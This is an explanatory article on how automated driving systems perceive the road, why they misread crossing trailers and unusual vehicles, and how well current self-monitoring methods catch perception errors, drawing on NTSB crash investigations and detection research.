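# Do automated driving systems detect and signal their own perception errors before a crash?

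## How an automated car perceives the road, and what counts as a perception error

Driving automation systems steer a car and control its speed for long stretches. Some need a human driver to supervise them, and others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. All of them rely on an internal picture of the road, which software builds many times a second from cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The picture is sometimes wrong, as in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, when a Tesla using driver assistance drove under a trailer crossing the highway.

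A perception error is a mistake in the software's picture of the road. The software may miss an object, mistake it for something else, put it in the wrong place, lose track of it or predict the wrong path for it. Keser and Knoll (2026) acknowledge in *LFA*, a paper on catching such errors while the car drives, that no detector can be guaranteed never to err. It therefore matters whether the car's own software detects the error and whether anyone is warned while there is still time to brake.

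### From the sensors to the steering

Most systems build their picture of the road in stages. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, describes the standard arrangement as a one-way sequence of separate modules. One detects objects, the next tracks them over time, and another predicts where they will go. A planner then picks the car's path. To illustrate these stages, suppose a white delivery van pulls out of a side road on the right, fifty metres ahead.

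The sensors first have to register the van. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, for example, has five radar units, a forward camera at the top of the windscreen and a detailed road map, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport crashes in the United States. Low sun, fog, a dirty lens or a parked lorry in the way can leave too little of the van in the raw data for any later stage to use.

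In the next step, detection, a neural network draws a box around each object it finds in the camera image. It gives each box a confidence score, which is meant to express how far the rest of the software should rely on that box, and boxes that score below a threshold are discarded. The network can miss a van, or it can draw a box where there is only a shadow. Engineers can trade one error against the other by moving the threshold, but they can't eliminate both that way. If the scores were well calibrated, about 80 percent of the detections that score 0.8 would be correct, but Keser and Knoll report that scores often match real accuracy badly. A more basic problem is that a van the network misses altogether has no box and therefore no score, so other software has no low score to act on.

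Classification labels the box as a van, car, pedestrian or cyclist, for example, and the same network usually does this in the same pass. Later stages use the label to predict how the object will move. If the software mistakes the side of the van for a roadside sign, it is unlikely to predict that the van will pull out. The label on an object can also keep changing, as it did in the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

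A single box shows where an object is but not where it was before. Tracking adds that history by matching the boxes in each new image to the boxes in earlier ones. *To New Beginnings* calls doing this in real time, among many moving objects, the central challenge of tracking. If the van passes behind a lamp post and the tracker fails to match it when it reappears, the software treats it as a new object with no history.

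That loss makes prediction worse, because prediction depends largely on an object's past movement. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of ways to build driving software, explains that the system uses an object's tracked history to estimate its speed and position in the lane, and uses those to predict its path. If a van has waited at the junction for three seconds, the system may predict that it will keep waiting. Such a forecast also counts as a perception error, because the planner receives it as part of the same picture. The planner then has to choose a path and speed that keep clear of everything in the picture, and a controller turns that choice into steering and braking.

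Errors at one stage carry over into the next. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, notes that modules typically pass on only a few facts about each object, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and that designers have yet to show a practical way to stop errors from accumulating between stages at driving speed. The planner in effect receives a short list of objects, and if a van is missing from it, the list looks the same as it would if the van were not there. Laboratory results can hide this problem. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review, points out that researchers often test prediction software on noise-free inputs, which a car in traffic never has.

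Some newer designs merge several or all of the processing stages into one network. This may reduce the information lost between stages. Advocates of separate modules argue, probably correctly, that merging them also makes it harder to find out afterwards at which stage the system lost track of an object, such as a van.

### Perception errors, design limits and planning errors

A car can also hit the van after perceiving it correctly. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software module by module in simulation, counts a planning error when the planned path collides with objects that the earlier modules detected. It checks the path against those modules' output rather than the true state of the road, so that a failure to detect something is not counted as a planning error. If the software detects the van and predicts that it will cross, but steers for a gap that will have closed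 by the time the car arrives, the error is in planning.

A design limit differs from a perception error because the system may detect an object correctly but be programmed not to respond to it. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, does not slow for stationary vehicles, even ones it has detected. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this rule because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The driver may still get a warning, because the Mach-E's forward collision warning (an alert that the car is about to hit something it has detected) is a separate system that covers stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It sounds only if the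 system's confidence that the object is a hazard is high enough.

A crash can involve both a perception error and a design limit. In February 2024, a Mach-E in Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that automatic emergency braking, which brakes without driver input when a collision appears imminent, had not engaged because the system did not detect a hazard ahead. That was a perception error, but a design limit would also have kept the cruise control from responding to the Honda at that speed, even if the sensors had detected it.

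Confidence thresholds make perception errors even harder to define. Ford also told the NTSB that its emergency braking needs high confidence from camera and radar together, and that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that level when approaching a stationary car at highway speed at night. Software may therefore detect an obstacle with low confidence and discard the detection. This seems best classed as a perception error, because the car acts on a model of the road that omits the obstacle, though an engineer could fairly attribute the omission to the choice of threshold.

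### Who has to notice

Who is supposed to catch a perception error depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines Levels 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and US regulators have adopted the document's terms. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here.

At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and catches the system's failures. SAE International's definition of a "system failure" excludes momentary lapses at this level that result from inherent design limits. So if a Level 2 car briefly misses a van because of such a limit and gives no warning, that is not a system failure under the definition.

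At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. The human may stop watching but must take over on request. The system must detect whether it has a fault or is about to leave its domain, issue a timely request, and be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. SAE International says the human at this level does not monitor anything and is only "receptive", like somebody who hears a fire alarm without having watched it. It does expect this person to respond without being told to an evident breakdown, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side. When the system overlooks a van, the person feels no such physical cue. If the system fails silently, with no warning, fault message or request for help before the consequences appear, nobody at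 Level 3 is responsible for noticing.

At Level 4, no human needs to take over. The system must handle its own failures and, if it cannot keep driving, bring the car to a stable stop. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road a human driver could manage.

Under the standard, systems at Level 3 and above are supposed to monitor their own performance. This doesn't show that they can, because the levels describe each party's intended role, and SAE International explicitly says that actual performance may differ.

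The term "automated driving system" strictly means Level 3 and above, but it is often used more loosely, and many of the crashes that investigators have examined, including those in San Antonio and Delray Beach, involved Level 2. One reason is that Level 2 systems are more common. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page on reporting rules from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems and that automated driving systems are still in development. Companies that file crash reports with NHTSA have at times entered one kind as the other. The distinction affects what can be concluded when a car gives no warning before a crash. The lack of a warning is compatible with the design of a Level 2 system, but at Level 3 or 4 it means that the system failed to notice the problem, because no one else was responsible for doing so.

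### Four questions to ask of any failure

Asking whether a car "noticed" its mistake runs several things together. It helps to take them one at a time:

1. Did the system err?
2. Did anything inside it register the error?
3. Did it send a signal?
4. Did the signal come early enough to use?

Establishing that the system erred requires comparing its output with an independent reference. Keser and Knoll, for example, compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn on the same images. Two boxes match if they have the same class and the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. If any labelled object in an image goes unmatched, the whole image counts as an error, so a missed car on the horizon counts as much as a missed pedestrian in front of the bumper. A car in traffic can't use this definition to check itself because it has no human-drawn boxes for comparison.

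The car therefore needs a substitute to register the error. It might compare two sensors that ought to agree, or run self-monitoring software, which judges during the drive whether perception can be trusted (researchers also call this introspection). After a crash, investigators look for traces of such a judgement in the logs, but the logs may be missing. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored what each sensor detected, and with what confidence, kept no data on the crash. Other records show that the car never requested emergency braking, but not whether the camera or the radar alone had detected the Honda.

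A system can detect its own error without alerting anyone. Keser and Knoll's software labels each image "error" or "no error", and a carmaker would have to connect that label to a response, such as asking the human to take over or stopping the car automatically. An alarm also has to come early enough. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 33 metres per second, so an accurate alarm one second before impact leaves the driver 33 metres in which to hear it, understand it and brake.

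### What each signal reports

Cars give their occupants many signals, and crash reports mention many of them, but most are about something other than a perception error.

| Signal | What sets it off | What it can reveal about a perception error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | A detected object that the car is about to hit | Nothing: detection has worked |
| Hands-off or eyes-off alert | The driver's hands, gaze or head position | Nothing: it concerns the driver |
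| Fault message | A broken component | Errors may follow |
| Degradation alert | Sensors or software working below the needed level, for instance in glare or fog | Errors are more likely |
| Takeover request (Level 3) | A fault, or the approaching edge of the design domain | Possibly a registered error, depending on the cause |
| Remote assistance request (driverless car) | A situation the system cannot manage | Possibly a registered doubt about an object |

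The forward collision warning is the easiest to misread. In the Mach-E, a chime and a visual display come on when the system detects a hazard ahead. If the chime sounds, the software has detected the van. A very late warning may suggest that the software missed the van for a while, but the system gives the warning because it has now detected the van, not because it has recognized the earlier miss. If the software never detects the van, the warning stays off. SAE International excludes collision warnings and emergency braking from its levels of driving automation because, in its view, they don't change the driver's role.

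Hands-off alerts come from driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is paying attention. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, a visual alert appears after 15 seconds without steering input. In either mode, a camera tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert after five continuous seconds away from the road, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the clock. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total, yet the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. The driver monitor performed poorly, but even a perfect one could not have detected a Honda in the lane, because its camera points at the driver. Hands-off alerts in a log are therefore not evidence that the system had detected an obstacle or its own failure to find one.

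Fault messages come closer to signaling a perception error because they concern the machine itself. SAE International gives the example of a camera that fails and can no longer detect lane markings reliably. The feature displays a malfunction message and switches off at the same moment, and the driver has to steer immediately. If the camera works but its software misses a van, no such message appears, because nothing is broken. Glare or fog can trigger a degradation alert, but that alert would appear whether or not a van was there.

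Takeover requests have different kinds of causes. The standard's examples include a failed radar, a crash scene that blocks the freeway, and lane lines that stay hidden for too long. None of these examples involves the system discovering that working sensors have given it a false picture, which self-monitoring would have to do. Legal duties to warn are separate from what a given signal can reveal.

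Requests for remote assistance, in which a driverless car gets information or advice from a person elsewhere, can in principle reveal a perception error. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant can correct this error because the car has detected something and stopped, whereas mistaking a van for empty road would not trigger a request.

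## Why crossing traffic and large vehicles are misread

Driving software can miss a truck with a long trailer, one of the largest objects a car can meet, less because of the truck's size than because of the direction it moves in and the side of it that faces the car. In the Delray Beach crash, for example, the Tesla was travelling at 69 mph (30.8 metres per second) and the truck was crossing from its right at about 11 mph (4.9 metres per second), according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

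### What radar measures when a truck crosses

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. When the distance to an object shrinks, the echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and the radar converts this Doppler shift into a speed. That speed covers only motion along the straight line between the radar and the object. The Doppler measurement therefore can't capture sideways motion, as Fang, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects with car radar.

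A fixed object also seems to approach, because the car is driving towards it. Its closing speed is v cos θ, where v is the car's speed and θ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the line to the object. A truck crossing at speed u adds u sin θ on the side it is coming from and subtracts the same amount on the side it is heading for. At the Delray Beach speeds, the closing speeds in metres per second are:

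| Direction from the car | Fixed object | Truck crossing from the right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° to the left | 30.33 | 29.48 | −0.85 |
| Straight ahead | 30.80 | 30.80 | 0 |
| 10° to the right | 30.33 | 31.18 | +0.85 |
| 45° to the right | 21.78 | 25.24 | +3.46 |

When the truck is straight ahead, its side gives the same reading as a road sign. At ten degrees off axis, the truck's motion changes a reading of about 30 by only 0.85.

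The ends of a truck are far enough off the radar's axis for their measured velocity to differ more from that of a fixed object, but they are outside the car's lane. *SAFERad* (2025), a paper on using radar data for safety functions, puts the velocity resolution of most automotive radars at around 0.25 metres per second. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, the measured velocity of the part of the truck inside the lane differs from that of a fixed object by less than this until the car is about 36 metres away. At 69 mph, this leaves 1.2 seconds before impact.

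Most moving traffic doesn't cause this problem. In *Dynamic Occupancy Grids for Object Detection*, Ronecker, Schratter and colleagues (2024) found, in a large set of recorded radar data, that more than 90 percent of moving cars, large vehicles and two-wheelers gave readings above 0.5 metres per second after the sensing car's own motion was subtracted. They name vehicles crossing in front of the sensing car as an exception.

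Radar can also detect a crossing vehicle earlier, while it is still well off to one side. Freightliner plans to start building trucks with Cross Traffic Assist in January 2027. It uses radar to monitor vehicles crossing at intersections, and can warn the driver and brake, according to Truck News' *Freightliner adds new safety features to Detroit Assurance suite*. Detecting a crossing vehicle this way is harder when a fast car approaches a slow truck. At the Delray Beach speeds, the part of the trailer that the car will hit stays about 9 degrees off axis throughout the approach, so it is never at a wide angle to the radar.

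### Why software discards stationary returns

If a crossing truck resembles a fixed object, braking for everything that looks like one would also mean braking for guard rails, signs, buildings and bridges, nearly all of which the car would pass safely. Static surroundings like these account for over 90 percent of the 118.9 million radar points in *RadarScenes* (2021), a public dataset from about 100 kilometres of road.

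Bridges and sign gantries are especially difficult because many car radars measure height poorly. From bumper height 80 metres away, the middle of a trailer's side and the underside of a sign five metres up are less than two degrees apart. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites test data from comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software, in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events. Ten events is a tiny sample, but the concern is common, and it also led Ford not to let its cruise control slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

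Engineers therefore often filter out stationary returns before looking for vehicles. For each return, the software calculates the closing speed that a fixed object in that direction would have. If the measured speed is close enough, the software treats the return as stationary. *A Novel Approach to Vehicle Pose Estimation using Automotive Radar* (2021) uses a tolerance of 0.5 metres per second. With that tolerance, any part of the Delray Beach truck within about 6 degrees of straight ahead would count as fixed. The paper's experiment took place at about 15 km/h and did not involve emergency braking, so a production system may well use a different tolerance. The tolerance can't be very small, however, because at 69 mph a 1 percent error in measuring the car's own speed shifts the calculated closing speed by 0.3 metres per second.

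Fang and colleagues use a broader filter. Strong echoes leak into neighbouring directions, so their software suppresses echoes at every speed, relative to the car, that a fixed object could have at any angle in view. They acknowledge that this also removes a small portion of moving road users, mainly slower ones ahead travelling the same way. It would also suppress the part of a crossing truck that has already passed the car's centre line. At 10 degrees to the right, the rest of the truck would fall outside the suppressed range by less than 0.4 metres per second, before any tolerance is added.

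Once the software has grouped a truck with stationary radar returns, the truck may be hard to separate out again. *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) notes that most methods for sorting radar points pick out moving objects and leave static ones mixed with false detections.

### Requiring two sensors to agree

To further reduce false alarms, many cars apply emergency braking only when the camera and the radar both detect the hazard. This also makes them miss more real hazards. Suppose each sensor misses 10 percent of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless scenes, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 1 percent of hazards and brakes needlessly in about 2 percent of harmless scenes. If both must agree, needless braking drops to 0.01 percent of harmless scenes, but the car misses 19 percent of hazards.

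Requiring camera and radar to agree before braking can be a reasonable trade on average, because harmless scenes vastly outnumber real hazards. It works much worse for a crossing trailer, which is difficult for the radar because of its direction and for the camera because of its shape. If each sensor independently missed half of all crossing trailers, a car that needed both would fail to brake for three-quarters of them. Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking required this agreement and that camera and radar never matched on the Delray Beach truck.

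The rule can also prevent the system from acting on a correct detection of a stopped car. In March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia. The Mach-E's combined camera and radar system registered the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact but did not request emergency braking. Because the camera had found no threat, the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger braking. The Hyundai was about 15 metres away by then, so braking could have done little, but the same requirement would apply to an earlier detection.

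Warnings can have a lower threshold than braking because a needless chime does less harm. On the Mach-E, the radar alone can trigger a forward collision warning for a moving object. A crossing truck would presumably not trigger this radar-only warning if the software had already classed it as stationary.

### What makes a trailer hard for a camera

A camera doesn't rely on Doppler shifts, so it should be able to compensate for the radar, but whether it does depends largely on the images used to train the detector. Cars spend most of their time following other vehicles, so ordinary driving footage contains far more rear ends than trailer sides. The back of a car is compact, with a pair of lights and tyres that meet the road just below them, while a trailer seen from the side is a long, plain rectangle with wheels near the ends. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can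 delay its system in classifying a vehicle as a target, or prevent it from doing so.

Low contrast also makes a trailer's edges faint, as when a white side panel is against a bright sky or an unlit one is against a dark background. A detector that looks for a vehicle's outline may then give the trailer a confidence score so low that the software discards the detection.

Software that looks for drivable road may also mark the gap under a trailer as clear, because a camera can record the road continuing on the far side through the space between the axles. The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the ground, too low for the car's windscreen and roof to fit under.

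A trailer's raised lower edge can also distort the distance estimate. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer it from clues such as an object's apparent size or the point where it touches the road. On a flat road, the lower that point is in the image, the closer the object. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the software mistakes the trailer's lower edge, only 0.3 metres below the camera, for the point of contact. It would then overestimate the distance by a factor of 1.4/0.3, or almost five, and place a trailer 40 metres away at nearly 190 metres. Real systems use several clues at once, and finding the trailer's wheels or comparing successive images would correct much of the error. An error of this kind could still lead a car to detect a trailer but judge it too far away to brake for.

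At close range, a crossing trailer may fill the camera's whole view, leaving no outline to recognize. This probably explains fewer misses than one might expect, because it happens well after the car should have started braking. A 53-foot (16-metre) trailer spans the full width of a 50-degree camera view only when it is about 17 metres away, roughly half a second before a car travelling at 69 mph would hit it.

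### How large vehicles score in tests

Detectors are still rather good at recognizing large vehicles on the usual benchmarks. Researchers typically report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalizes false detections. Fang and colleagues' radar system scores 97.3 for large vehicles and 93.5 for cars, compared with 66.9 for people and 65.6 for two-wheelers. The best earlier method in their comparison scores 78.8 for large vehicles and 74.7 for cars.

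Those figures may be too favorable. When preparing the test's correct answers, the researchers filtered out stationary radar returns before checking whether each object was visible to the radar, so a truck that the filter erased may not have counted as a miss. The scores also combine all directions of travel, so excellent results for trucks ahead and oncoming trucks could hide poor results for crossing trucks.

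Studies of other sensors report similar results. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) tests roadside lidar units and finds that they generally detect larger motor vehicles better, and locate them more accurately, than small or slender road users, because larger vehicles give the laser more surface to hit. In *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026), a detector that combines camera and lidar data scores above 84 for buses, trucks and trailers, and performs worst on distant cars. However, 88 percent of the test labels were already in the data released for training. The scores for large vehicles appear to come from that overlap, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on vehicles outside the training data.

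A vehicle's large size mostly helps automated driving systems perceive it correctly, but not when the vehicle has an unusual shape or is seen from an unusual angle. Average scores include too few of these cases to reveal the problem.

### Vehicles that bend, tow or lie on their side

Some vehicles are misread even after the software has detected them. Most detectors describe an object with a single rectangular box with one length, width and heading. Trackers and predictors then assume that the box is rigid and will move roughly in the direction it faces, which works well for a car.

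An articulated bus has a joint in the middle. If the rear 8 metres of the bus are at 30 degrees to the front, a single box aligned with the front section puts the tail 4 metres to one side of its true position, more than the width of a lane. Two boxes fit the shape better, but the software then has to link them and predict that the rear one will follow the front one round the corner. A Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in 2023.

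A pickup towed backwards faces one way and travels the other, and it may sit at an angle across the lane. Software that infers its path from its orientation will predict that it will move away when it will stay alongside, or the reverse. In 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same backwards-towed pickup within minutes of each other.

An overturned trailer shows approaching cars its roof or underside, with its wheels in the air. A detector may detect the trailer but mislabel it, and a predictor that relies on a label such as "truck" may predict that it will drive off. The trailer is also stationary, so a radar filter designed to discard stationary objects would discard it, and the car could hit it.

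Recent research systems still have difficulty with such shapes. *Horizon3D* (2026), which combines cameras and radar for long-range detection, represents objects as a sparse set of soft blobs. It has difficulty detecting vehicles in the "other vehicles" category because a few blobs don't cover their long, continuous bodies well. *FOMO-3D* (2026), a camera and lidar detector, has a separate class for towed objects on highways, yet it labels a truck as a trailer in one published example. That mistake could affect a predictor, since a trailer should have something pulling it.

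Assumptions about motion also affect speed estimates. To turn a radar reading into a vehicle's full speed, Fang and colleagues assume that nearby vehicles travel along the road in line with the car. They note that this biases the estimate when a vehicle is crossing or turning.

### What lidar, imaging radar and occupancy networks change

Lidar avoids several of these problems because it measures distance directly. The side of a trailer 40 metres away returns a wall of points whether or not the software recognizes it as a trailer, and the height of those points shows that it is not a bridge. Ordinary lidar estimates speed by comparing successive sweeps. Newer units also measure Doppler speed at each point, which helps most where data is scarce. In *AevaScenes* (2026), a benchmark that bears the name of the lidar maker Aeva, adding Doppler speed to a single sweep raised average precision by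 27.1 to 37.3 points for moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away with only 5 to 10 laser points on them. With five sweeps, the gain shrank to between 4.1 and 7.2 points, presumably because comparing sweeps already reveals motion. Doppler speed would help even less with a crossing truck, because Doppler lidar also measures speed only along the line of sight.

Imaging radar uses many more antennas than conventional radar, so it measures angle, and usually height, more finely. That makes it easier to tell a trailer from a gantry. Keeping more of the raw signal should help too. In one example from Fang and colleagues, conventional processing reduces 12.5 million radar cells to 262 points, too few to recover the outline of most vehicles. Sideways speed remains difficult to measure. *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model* (2025) proposes estimating it from how the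 Doppler reading changes as the object moves across the view. The effect is stronger at higher radio frequencies, which future car radars will probably use, according to the paper.

Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which are full, without first naming the object that fills them. An overturned trailer or a bent bus therefore needs no box or label of its own. An older, related method by Ronecker and colleagues builds a flat grid from radar data. It gives each cell a probability of being free, static, dynamic or unknown, and it keeps stationary returns on the map. If the software mistakes a crossing truck for a fixed object, the car still has an obstacle to brake for, though with the wrong predicted path.

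Their grid can also correct some of these mistakes. If a cell held a fast-moving object a moment ago, the software lowers the probability that the cell is now static. If an object appears in space that was reliably empty, the software treats it as having moved there. Both corrections should help with a crossing trailer, since it enters open road and, at 4.9 metres per second, covers the same spot for over three seconds.

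Occupancy methods don't remove the underlying uncertainty, though. A camera-based network still has to infer depth, which is hard when a panel barely stands out from the sky. Someone also has to decide how probable an obstacle must be before the car brakes, and that threshold still trades missed hazards against false alarms. An occupied cell also doesn't show that the front and back of a bus belong to the same vehicle.

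### Cameras alone or several sensors

Carmakers disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Tesla began building cars without radar in 2021 and relies on cameras. Supporters of this approach point out that roads are designed for human eyes, and that radar gets little information from brake lights, signs and lane markings. Cameras are cheap, so a manufacturer can put several on every car and collect training footage from all of them. Sensors can also conflict. If the radar reports an obstacle at every bridge, engineers have to accept false braking or make the software ignore the radar in these hard cases, in which case the radar adds little.

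Advocates of using several sensors reply that different sensors fail for different reasons. Darkness and low contrast weaken a camera image but have little effect on lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Some suppliers are combining sensors even for driver assistance. Wasson reports in *Aeva 4D LiDAR selected for Bendix Class 8 safety systems* that Bendix, which makes safety systems for heavy trucks, will add lidar to its next generation of collision mitigation. This is a commercial announcement, not a test result, but it suggests that Bendix sees a benefit in adding lidar to its current sensors.

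For crossing trailers, the case for several sensors seems stronger, but an additional sensor is most useful if it is good enough for the software to act on it without confirmation. The Delray Beach Tesla had both radar and cameras, and the second sensor didn't help because neither could trigger the brakes alone. Acting on a single sensor is easier to justify for lidar than for a radar that confuses trailers with bridges. The detection scores don't settle the dispute, because the studies use different roads, sensors and labels.

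Using different kinds of sensors also gives a car more ways to detect its own errors. If the lidar detects a solid surface where the camera software reports open road, one of them must be wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views or successive images, but a white trailer against a white sky may be equally faint in all of them.

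## Can software estimate its own perception errors? Methods and benchmark results

A missed truck is much harder to flag than one detected with low confidence, because the detector gives no confidence score to an object it doesn't report. Some of the usual safety checks also fail for missed objects. *EvoEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving software, lists time to collision among the standard rule-based checks. This is the number of seconds before the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their speed and direction. Such checks take little computation and are easy to interpret, but software can't calculate a time to collision with a vehicle it hasn't detected.

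Some objects are missed because the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. The network may, for example, draw a box around a van but score it only 0.15. Lowering the threshold would recover that van, but not every missed object. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, on road images that included bad weather and darkness, and kept every box that scored at least 0.001. The detector still had no matching box for 11 to 18 percent of the labelled objects. Catching those objects requires information other than the box scores, such as data from a second sensor or from the inner layers of the network.

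### Calibrated scores

Calibration is the simplest way to correct misleading scores. Engineers run the detector on labelled images not used in training, group the boxes by score and count how many in each group contain a real object. If only 60 percent of the boxes that score 0.8 do, they remap 0.8 to 0.6. This makes the scores more accurate, but the common methods keep the boxes in the same order and don't find objects that the detector missed.

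Accurate probabilities help the software decide which boxes to keep. Suppose a designer will accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box with probability p of being real adds 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it adds p missed objects, equivalent to λp false alarms. Keeping it is therefore better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), the rule Taylor and colleagues use. With λ = 10, the software keeps every box with at least a 9.1 percent chance of being real.

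The rule works only while p is accurate, and a change in weather can make it inaccurate. Taylor and colleagues fitted their probabilities on 21,831 frames from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. On other BDD100K images, the calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the probabilities on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, sand and snow. In fog, 17 percent of the boxes near the 9.1 percent cutoff were real. The software was understating the chance that a faint shape was a vehicle, which is the more dangerous direction of error because the software then discards boxes it should keep.

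### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A single score also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from noise in the data, such as rain on the lens, and more training would not remove it. The other comes from gaps in the training data, which may have included few vehicles of a given shape.

An ensemble separates uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty in the model. Suppose engineers train five networks on the same images from different random starting points, and the networks estimate a van's distance as 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 metres, each with a predicted standard deviation of 2 metres. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances (4) plus the variance of the five estimates (50), which gives a standard deviation of about 7.3 metres. Nearly all of the variance comes from the disagreement between networks, so the main problem is uncertainty in the model. If all five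 networks estimated 50 metres with a predicted standard deviation of 7.3 metres, the total would be about the same, but it would come from noise.

A Bayesian neural network gets a similar result from one network by giving its internal weights probability distributions instead of fixed values. The software draws new weights for each run and measures how much the answers vary. The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so engineers approximate it, for example by switching off random parts of the network in each run.

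Either method can help with a missed object if the networks disagree about it. If two of the five draw a box around the van, the disagreement signals a possible error even though the other three detect only open road. But when all five miss the van, they agree, so the software registers little uncertainty. This is a serious weakness for crossing trailers, because networks trained on the same footage have all had few examples of trailers seen from the side. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

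Even when the networks find an object, the spread of their answers can be far too narrow. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Timans and colleagues on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. An ensemble's ranges contained the object's true box only 21 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent.

### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach checks whether the image resembles the training data, without using the detector's output. One version represents each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the network, then measures how far the new image's list is from the nearest lists in the training data. A large distance suggests that the detector was not trained on similar images.

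*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well such methods predict that a YOLOv8 detector has missed a person in a COCO photograph. Like most papers on self-monitoring, it reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Three tests for unfamiliar inputs scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing.

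The likely reason is that unfamiliar images are not necessarily the difficult ones. Detectors miss pedestrians half hidden behind parked vans even though the sight is ordinary, while an odd billboard is unfamiliar but harmless. The same tests did better on cartoons, sketches, paintings and similar images, where the style itself confuses the detector, with a best score of 0.689.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) got mixed results on driving data in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. For a network that plans the car's path, the unfamiliarity of the camera features predicted bad plans no better than chance (AUROC 0.500). For a network that maps the lanes, the AUROC was 0.729. Such tests are probably useful in sandstorms or in a country with different road markings. They seem less suited to a trailer crossing a sunny highway, because most of that image looks like ordinary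 training data.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor scores 0.929 on the COCO photographs. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of danger. When the monitor is set to reject 5 percent of the images that are fine, the detector finds 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepts, compared with 64.3 percent in all images. In images of rain, snow and fog, the gain is smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their monitor, because it learned from labelled examples of failures, which the three other tests did not have. The monitor also doesn't find the people the detector missed. A car cannot skip a difficult image, so each rejected image would have to lead to some action, such as slowing down.

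### Conformal prediction

Unlike the methods described so far, conformal prediction guarantees an error bound, which it sets using held-out data. The most important version for detectors adjusts the confidence threshold until the detector misses few enough objects.

The designer first chooses a budget α, for example 20 percent of objects missed. The software then runs on n labelled calibration images and computes R, the average fraction of objects missed, at every possible threshold. It picks the highest threshold for which

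n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra terms add a safety margin because the number of images is limited. With 100 images, keeping R at or below 19.2 percent keeps the expected miss fraction on a new image at or below 20 percent, whatever detector the car uses.

This guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Driving constantly breaks this assumption, because fog lasts many minutes and may be rare in the calibration set. Taylor and colleagues found that, with a 20 percent budget, one threshold for all the DAWN images missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night.

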